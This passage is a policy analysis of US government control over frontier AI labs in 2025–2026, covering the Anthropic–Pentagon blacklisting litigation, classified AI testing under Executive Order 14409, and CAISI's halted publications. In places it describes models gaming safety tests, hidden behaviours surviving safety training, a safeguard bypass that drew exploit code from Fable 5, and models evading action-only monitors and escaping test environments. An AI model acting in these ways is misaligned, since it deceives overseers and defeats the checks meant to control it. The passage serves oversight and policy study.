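Shared assumptions could widen the gap. If the second cleared team thinks so much like the first that it finds only the same flaws, their combined chance of finding a flaw drops from 36 percent to 20 percent. Ten outside teams would also have only a 10 percent combined chance if they all ran the same test, so their advantage depends on trying different approaches.

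The Drell panel found a blind spot that weapon designers shared. The designers had long used two-dimensional computer models to study how an accident might set off a warhead. Three-dimensional models, which faster computers made possible in the late 1980s, showed that the older ones could be misleading and that the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion was higher than designers had believed for some warheads. A second group of reviewers using the old models would probably have missed this. The panel wanted the government to keep two completely independent design teams.

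Requiring clearances makes such diversity harder to achieve. The panel noted that expertise in nuclear weapons was concentrated in a few contractors and laboratories, so reviewers were likely to have trained and worked together. AI expertise is more widely spread, but a project that cleared only former employees of two or three labs would lose much of that advantage.

### What reviewers of a secret AI project would need

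Reviewers would need to work with the model's weights, because typing in questions only shows them how the model answers. With the weights, they can also study its internal activity and retrain a copy to bring out abilities it normally refuses to use. They could do this at the project's own site without the weights leaving, but they would need enough computing power and control over their own tests.

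Training records would show which behaviour earned rewards, which experiments failed, and whether developers had trained the model on tests they later used as evidence of safety. A good score on such a test might show only that the model had learned to pass it.

Because a secret project might never release its best models, reviewers would need to know which of the project's systems a model could reach, what it was allowed to do without approval, and how staff had handled alarms. A report written before internal use began would miss most of this. The nuclear safety board keeps resident inspectors at major weapons sites, and an AI review body could also station people inside the project.

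Cleared reviewers would also need to interview staff without managers present. Cross-examination at the reactor cooling hearings showed how much direct questioning can add. An interview might reveal that engineers had doubts about a measurement that the records don't mention.

Congress could protect this access by funding the reviewers directly for several years and requiring the project to answer serious findings within days. It could also require the reviewers' approval before the next training run, as Hastings-Woodhouse proposes.

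Some findings would have to stay secret, since explaining exactly how a model got past its monitors could help someone repeat it. The reviewers could still publish how many serious problems remained unresolved, whether the project had refused them anything, and any disagreement they had with its decisions. The Drell panel's report was much more detailed than that. Readers could not check the secret evidence, but they would know when to ask Congress to examine it.

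### A proposal for outside assessors

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a form of cleared review for the classified testing under Executive Order 14409. The order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. The NSA's director is to help set the secret threshold and decide which models meet it, and no outsider checks the result.

Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint independent assessors from federally funded research centres. These are organisations outside the civil service that work mainly for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, so they could start without the long wait new reviewers would face. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI companies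 whose models they would assess.

The centres are less independent of the government. One of the proposed centres, the Institute for Defense Analyses, also supplies analysts to the Pentagon's test office, whose budget Hegseth cut by nearly 80 percent. An assessor that relies on the Defense Department for most of its income might hesitate to embarrass the department. That hesitation would matter more if the department ran the AI project than it does while private companies build the models.

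The assessors would also examine a narrow question, whether a model is good at hacking. To judge whether it might deceive its overseers, they would need training records and staff interviews, which a hacking assessment does not require. These centres have less experience with frontier alignment than with cybersecurity, so they might have to recruit from the labs.

Federal agencies would keep the final decision. The proposal would have NIST publish the criteria for "trusted partners", the companies that get early access to powerful models, but no one could tell from the criteria whether an agency had overruled its assessors. Congress could fix this with little effort by requiring the agency to notify the relevant committees each time and include the assessors' reasons.

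## What national-security contracts have done to AI labs' safety limits since 2024

Frontier models already run on classified government networks, but private companies still build and own them. The contracts for this work are the best early evidence of how partial state control affects safety practice. Since 2024 several leading labs have relaxed their rules on military use. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models, and in January 2026 it extended this demand to all its AI contracts. Anthropic insisted on keeping two limits, and the government tried to cut it off from every federal agency and defence contractor.

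### From bans on military use to classified networks

In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons. That June Anthropic began letting selected agencies use its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. In November Anthropic joined Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to defence and intelligence agencies, and Meta opened its Llama models to the US military. In December OpenAI agreed to work with the weapons maker Anduril on defences against drones. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

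The labs then began making products for the government. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work that refuse fewer requests involving classified material. In June OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and in July Anthropic, Google and xAI won agreements with the same ceiling.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. xAI and OpenAI agreed to terms for classified networks in February, and news organizations reported a similar Google deal in April. In May the Pentagon announced a group of such agreements, which also included Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia.

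| Arrangement | Who sets the limits on use | What the lab's safety staff can see | What the public can know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov, until February 2026 | Anthropic, by contract, in addition to the law | Neither the users' requests nor the running model | A great deal, because Anthropic sued |
| OpenAI, from February 2026 | The law, plus terms OpenAI negotiated | Researchers with clearances take part, according to OpenAI | The parts of the contract OpenAI chose to publish |
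| Google and xAI, 2026 | The law, as the government interprets it | Little public information | Announcements and press reports |

Anthropic had very little power over Claude Gov once the Pentagon was using it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company held a Top Secret facility clearance, gained after 18 months of vetting, but it could not see what military users asked the model, and its limits were only promises in a contract. A monitor gave each request a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. On its commercial service, by contrast, Anthropic can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. If Claude Gov had begun to misbehave in some new way, Anthropic's staff, who were best able to recognise the problem, would have heard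 about it only if the Pentagon told them.

OpenAI announced its classified agreement hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes", but said the contract also ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. The models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters OpenAI controlled, and safety researchers with clearances would be involved. After criticism, OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance of Americans.

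In a leaked internal memo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called OpenAI's safety arrangements "safety theater". He was a competitor who had just lost the business, and outsiders cannot judge whether he was right without the full contract. If OpenAI's description is accurate, its safety staff can see more of their model's classified use than Anthropic's staff could.

### Two limits beyond the law

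Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told the company to drop all its restrictions. Anthropic already allowed offensive cyber operations and gave up most of its restrictions, but it refused to permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human control.

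Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. Amodei told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons, given how serious a mistake could be. This was the kind of technical judgement safety teams exist to make, and he said it came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". His objection to surveillance was mainly about rights. Agencies can legally buy some data about Americans' movements and browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into detailed profiles. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for this.

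A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the Pentagon wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a Fox News story carried by WFMD. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about what the military should do than about who could set the limits. Existing law left room for the military to change its mind. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not ban autonomous weapons.

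The Pentagon had a serious argument for refusing. Voters cannot remove the head of an AI company as they can a president, and an officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the Pentagon call them in real time to request an exception. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a critical supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses.

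This argument is stronger for surveillance than for weapons, because an elected official's authority does not make an unreliable model reliable. Unlike the contractor's managers before the Challenger launch, Anthropic stood by its advice when the Pentagon objected, but it offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He threatened to respond to a refusal by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, or by using the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

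Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every company doing business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies with no military role complied within days. On 28 February, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude.

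Hegseth formally designated Anthropic on 3 March under two laws. The next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times as much. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can tell a supplier's other customers to leave as well as cancel its own order.

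### Why a California judge ruled for Anthropic

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress had assigned disputes under the two laws to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled them unlawful on 27 August.

Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements. The only analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The private negotiations had stayed polite, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting.

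Michael had warned in the memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but undisputed evidence showed that it could not. A deployed Claude model stays the same until the Pentagon replaces it, and both the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each replacement before anyone uses it.

The government's lawyers then focused on the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future model. This fear is reasonable for AI in general, since Anthropic's own researchers showed in 2024 that a hidden harmful behaviour in a model could survive safety training. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, so its case depended on distrust of Anthropic.

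The law at issue in California covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin interpreted this as covert action, not openly insisting on a contract term. The law also requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures would not work, and Lin found no evidence that Hegseth had properly considered any. He could have used the normal process to stop buying Claude.

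The government did not defend Hegseth's order forbidding contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and conceded that no statute authorized it. Its lawyers had already described the formal designation much more narrowly. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley, they said contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers and could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a military system.

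### Why an appeals court ruled for the Pentagon

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during an active military conflict, saying Anthropic faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

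On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the most detailed account of its reasoning. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, concluded that the person doing this need not have a bad motive, so Anthropic's conduct could meet the definition even though the court had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

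Katsas acknowledged Anthropic's statement that it had no remote "kill switch", but answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the Pentagon could not keep using old models forever. The court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). In one case, health officials had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Katsas feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an important operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

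The majority also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. This conflicts with Lin's finding. Michael's memo supports her on the motive, since he listed Anthropic's dealings with the press among the reasons for the greater risk. The difference over the statutes is easier to explain, because Lin had applied the narrower law and Katsas had "no quarrel" with how she did so.

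The appeal ruling could affect ordinary safety work. A lab that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is deliberately changing how the model functions, so that it sometimes won't do what a user wants. The ruling does not forbid this, and the Pentagon buys models from other labs that do it. But if officials dislike a particular refusal, they may now be able to exclude the lab as a security risk without showing that the lab meant any harm.

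OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Pentagon was less worried about a supplier's technical control than about its claim to a veto. OpenAI says it runs live filters on its classified service, which gives it more immediate power to block a request than Anthropic had. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

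### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, because the law lists it alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Anthropic had openly enforced restrictions that the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

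On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to reconsider the ruling, arguing in its petition that it gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 20 November Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, noting that it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

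For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on those systems. Under Lin's ruling, it can't make contractors drop Anthropic altogether, and other agencies can use Claude. Some officials had wanted to use Claude anyway. In April, while the court cases continued, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and news organizations reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

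A lab can therefore refuse the Pentagon's terms and survive, but it risks losing its defence business and spending months in court. Trade associations told Lin that other contractors feared similar treatment. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about the dangers of AI.

### A nuclear partnership that improved safety

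Another federal partnership gave Anthropic's safety staff knowledge they could not have obtained alone. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, to find out whether Claude could help someone build one. The agency's experts could recognise a dangerous answer, but could not fully explain why it was dangerous to people without clearances.

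In August 2025 the two organizations announced a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. The agency gave Anthropic a list of warning signs it could safely share. Anthropic used the list to write artificial conversations for testing the classifier, so it did not have to give the agency customers' private messages. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous examples and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

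The classifier missed about one dangerous example in twenty, and real users' conversations were harder to judge than artificial ones. When events in the Middle East led more people to ask about nuclear weapons, it flagged some innocent questions. Anthropic reduced these errors by examining groups of conversations together, which gave more context.

The government helped here without taking control of Anthropic's model. Each side withheld the information it had to protect, and Anthropic published enough for other labs to try the same method. Outsiders still cannot judge whether the secret knowledge behind the warning signs was complete.

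The blacklisting also reached the National Nuclear Security Administration, which in March 2026 told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Anthropic could keep running a finished classifier, but it would need the agency's experts to update the warning signs it detects. A dispute about surveillance and weapons could therefore interrupt safety work that both sides wanted.

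### What a government stake would change

In June 2026, President Trump showed interest in public stakes in AI labs, which raised the possibility that the government could control labs through ownership. The government owns roughly 10 percent of Intel, but this stake gives officials little control because they agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

A similar stake in an AI lab would still give the government a financial interest in the lab's success. If an unsafe model earned large profits, delaying it would cost the Treasury money. This conflict could be a mild form of the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate. The government might also hesitate to blacklist a company it partly owned, so a stake could protect a lab from the kind of punishment Anthropic received.

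A golden share like the one in U.S. Steel could give officials much more power. They could use its veto to protect a safety team or to stop a lab from withdrawing a dangerous but profitable product, so the size of a government shareholding would be a poor guide to its effect on safety.

### Does "partial nationalization" fit?

The Cairo Review argues that authority over frontier models matters more than ownership of the companies. A useful test of partial nationalization is therefore whether officials can make a lab act against its own final decision. If they can, they have taken over part of an owner's power, regardless of who holds the shares.

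| Decision | Who had the final say in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Which military uses a contract allows | The Pentagon, if the lab wants the contract |
| Whether to accept the contract | The lab, at the risk of exclusion |
| What a model learns to refuse | The lab, though the Pentagon can reject the model |
| Whether to pause training | The lab |
| Whether to release a model to the public | Usually the lab, although the government restricted Fable 5 |
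| Who runs the safety team | The lab |

By this test, "soft nationalization" describes the contracts' effect more accurately than "partial nationalization" because it conveys increasing state control without claiming that the state already makes an owner's decisions. The Pentagon now largely decides which lawful uses the military may make of a model, and it can penalize a lab that disagrees. It has not taken control of training, pauses or safety staff. OpenAI could stop some of its own research in August 2026, and Anthropic still owns Claude and decides how to train it.

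If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, as he threatened, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits, the company could no longer have protected its safety judgement by giving up the contract. He might also have demanded a new version without certain refusals, which would have required Anthropic's own researchers to undo their work. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided whether the Act gives him that power.

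## What happened when US government AI testing became classified in 2026

The Pentagon's contracts changed how the military could use AI models, but each company kept its own safety findings. In June 2026 the government classified part of its own AI testing, and officials reportedly told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to stop publishing. This is the most direct evidence so far of what happens to openness when the state treats findings about frontier AI as national security information. The public lost less than it might seem, because CAISI had published little about American models for some time.

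### CAISI before June 2026

CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration set up under a 2023 executive order, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In December 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published a joint test of OpenAI's o1 model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025.

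After that, CAISI's detailed public evaluations were of Chinese models. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost and security. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed that autumn. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier (Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*).

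CAISI also tested American models before release, but mostly kept the results private. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that CAISI's early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency and left out other frontier developers.

CAISI was politically weak even before the new order. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. In May the Commerce Department deleted a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation.

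### What Executive Order 14409 requires

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's most sensitive networks, decides whether a model qualifies.

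Agencies also had to design a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets the threshold, then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The government helps choose the partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences. The order states that this section does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

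The wording on who may see the results is unclear. Agencies are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took this to mean the director decides when to share results. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, took it to mean the director decides which models are covered. On either reading, officials do not have to publish anything. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, adds that they do not have to give Congress an unclassified summary and that the order gives GAO no role.

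The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at deceiving its overseers could fall below the threshold. Theo Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants the government to consider biological weapons and automated AI research too. O'Brien wants the government to test models that companies use internally and never plan to release.

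The NSA has a further conflict of interest. Three days after the order, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA therefore judges the danger of models that it also wants to use. This conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's dual mandate, because the NSA does not build the models. But the NSA might still be reluctant to publicize a flaw that would help it spy on foreign computers.

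### The order to stop publishing and the Fable 5 restriction

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the new executive order into effect. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, these officials included Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results within the government. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

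Anthropic released Fable 5 that same day, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected cybersecurity partners. On 12 June the government barred all foreign nationals from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and did not explain the specific danger. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone.

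According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to find several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then found that many weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. The company still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

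Officials said much less about their reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick described two weeks of work with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. An outsider cannot tell from that phrase what the model had done wrong or what test it later passed.

Anthropic had an interest in making the danger look small. CAISI was better placed to give an independent opinion, but the public learned that opinion from Anthropic, which reports that CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and considered both extremely strong. Transformer reports that CAISI had also tested the model days before the restriction, but that its work seems to have had little influence on a decision driven by competing presidential advisers and business leaders. If so, publishing CAISI's results might have embarrassed those officials without changing their minds.

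The restriction also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. If it had lasted, any safety researchers among them could not have worked on the model whose safeguards the government wanted to improve. But officials also stopped a commercial release and got stronger safeguards than the company had thought necessary, which counts against the fear that officials always put speed before safety.

### Oversight of a framework nobody could read

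On 26 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) sent Cairncross and another White House official a letter asking them to let CAISI keep testing and, "to the extent possible", publish its research. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two agencies to work together. He cited the Wall Street Journal for the news that CAISI had to stop publishing. This suggests that Congress also depended on leaks.

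In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported on secret safety measures that officials and companies were preparing, and on complaints in Congress about an "ad-hoc" strategy. The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News. Outside researchers could not tell what participating companies had agreed to do if a test went badly.

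The NSA wanted a larger role. Its deputy director said on 27 August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The group answers to the president and his chief of staff, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune. Its members include Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Trump said it would consult consumers and public interest groups, so some of its work could be public. But an intelligence chief now led federal AI policy, and the Commerce Department's civilian testers had less influence.

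### The pause in code-breaking research

In December, VandeHei (2026) described a much broader effort in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. He reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime", but did not name the models or explain what was wrong with them.

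If VandeHei is right, officials have gone further than the June order suggests. The order does not authorize compulsory approval, so they must have either used another power, as they did with Fable 5, or persuaded companies to comply voluntarily. OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A company that depends on federal contracts and has seen what happened to Anthropic may find such a request hard to refuse.

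VandeHei also reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work.

Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources as saying that all three companies had paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November. It also reports that the NSA was considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work and to demand a first look at any major findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

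On 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had requested a pause (Barrett 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Several news organizations had reported the request, so the government probably did ask for something, but its exact terms are unclear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm a request, but his comments also fit that interpretation. He told a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies did this work and "who sees what when".

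One of the Reuters sources said Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and some estimates put Chinese AI only 90 days behind. If both figures were right and applied to cryptography, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of the lead it was meant to protect. The loss would be less serious if China was eight months behind, as CAISI's published estimate put it in the spring, though China has released better models since.

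The security expert Christopher Soghoian argued that foreign companies would do the research themselves, because nobody can keep "a monopoly over math". *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that other independent experts and large technology companies argued the controls would harm national security. Clearances could also divide research teams. One of the Reuters sources said some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

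### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI still published some evaluations after the order to stop publishing. On 17 July it released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on NIST's website. It has since published evaluations of GLM-5.3 and of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. NIST's list of CAISI publications also includes a joint exercise with Britain's institute, though the entry does not name a model. None of CAISI's other listed evaluations since June is of an American model.

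American models appear in these reports for comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the "reference U.S. models" (NIST's full assessment). That comparison helps a company choose between a Chinese and an American model, but it does not show how often the American models gave dangerous answers in situations that matter, or which of their faults CAISI asked developers to fix.

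CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3 charts how far it and other models got through each stage of turning a software flaw into a working attack. The government was evidently willing to publish cyber results of this kind. But Kimi K3 and the GLM models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and test them, so CAISI revealed little that a capable rival could not find out. A foreign government might use a similar chart of unreleased American models to work out which one was most worth stealing.

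CAISI has also continued to publish general advice. It is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves what people can do, and it has published practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. Labs can use this guidance to improve their own testing, but it cannot show outsiders whether a particular lab has tested its models well.

### What Britain published

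Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can publish much more about American models. On 1 December 2026, it reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

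The institute also disclosed why the result might exaggerate the danger to a real company. It had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake had given the models extra access at the start. The result gave readers independent support for OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

That month the institute also published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which reported that frontier models could increasingly solve difficult problems without writing out their reasoning. When told to escape from weak simulated test environments, recent models also more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The American hacking benchmark is not designed to measure monitoring problems like these.

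Secrecy is only one reason for the difference between the two countries. Transformer estimates that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable and Mythos credited the British institute with several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not publish, but its small budget would limit its testing even if it could publish everything.

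The British institute also has no power to block a release, and it needs the companies' cooperation. A company that thought publication would embarrass it might offer less access next time. American officials could argue that companies reveal more to a tester that keeps its findings confidential. The British results show that publication has not stopped OpenAI from cooperating so far.

### Whether the secrecy was justified

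The case for secrecy is strongest for the discoveries in cryptography. A description of a new attack could help anyone who understood the mathematics, and even naming the vulnerable algorithm would show rivals where to look. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about their findings privately, and on 2 December the NSA publicly urged organizations to upgrade their encryption. Three days later, the companies announced that each had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption used on the internet, though newer standards were not affected. VandeHei thought the officials had been smart and proactive.

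Outsiders also have some reason to believe that this danger is real. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The agency's confirmation is a useful check because it has its own experts, but it works closely with American intelligence and is unlikely to publish a serious disagreement.

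Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, acknowledges that keeping the hacking benchmark secret stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test questions. But the government could keep both benefits and still disclose the threshold in general terms, the number of models it has tested and whether it has stopped a release.

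| Government judgement | What outsiders can use to check it |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses in encryption are real | Two companies' joint statement and British confirmation |
| Companies should pause code-breaking research | Unnamed sources, Altman's comments and the NSA's response |
| Fable 5 was too dangerous to leave available | Anthropic's own tests and a brief explanation from Lutnick |
| Several other models should not go ahead | One news report with no names or reasons |

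The last judgement is the hardest to assess. Officials may have stopped models that would have caused serious harm, in which case there would be no disaster to see. They may also have stopped harmless models, or approved dangerous ones because a company had influential friends. Outsiders could not tell these cases apart. The independent assessors proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could, but only if they saw the rejected models as well as the approved ones.

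Some of this secrecy could be temporary. The government could publish its reasons for the pause once most organizations have moved to the newer encryption standards, because an attack on the old ones will then be less useful. It would still have to consider messages that spies had already copied and stored, hoping to decrypt them later. A report on why officials restricted Fable 5 could come much sooner, because Anthropic has already described the technique in general terms and blocked it.
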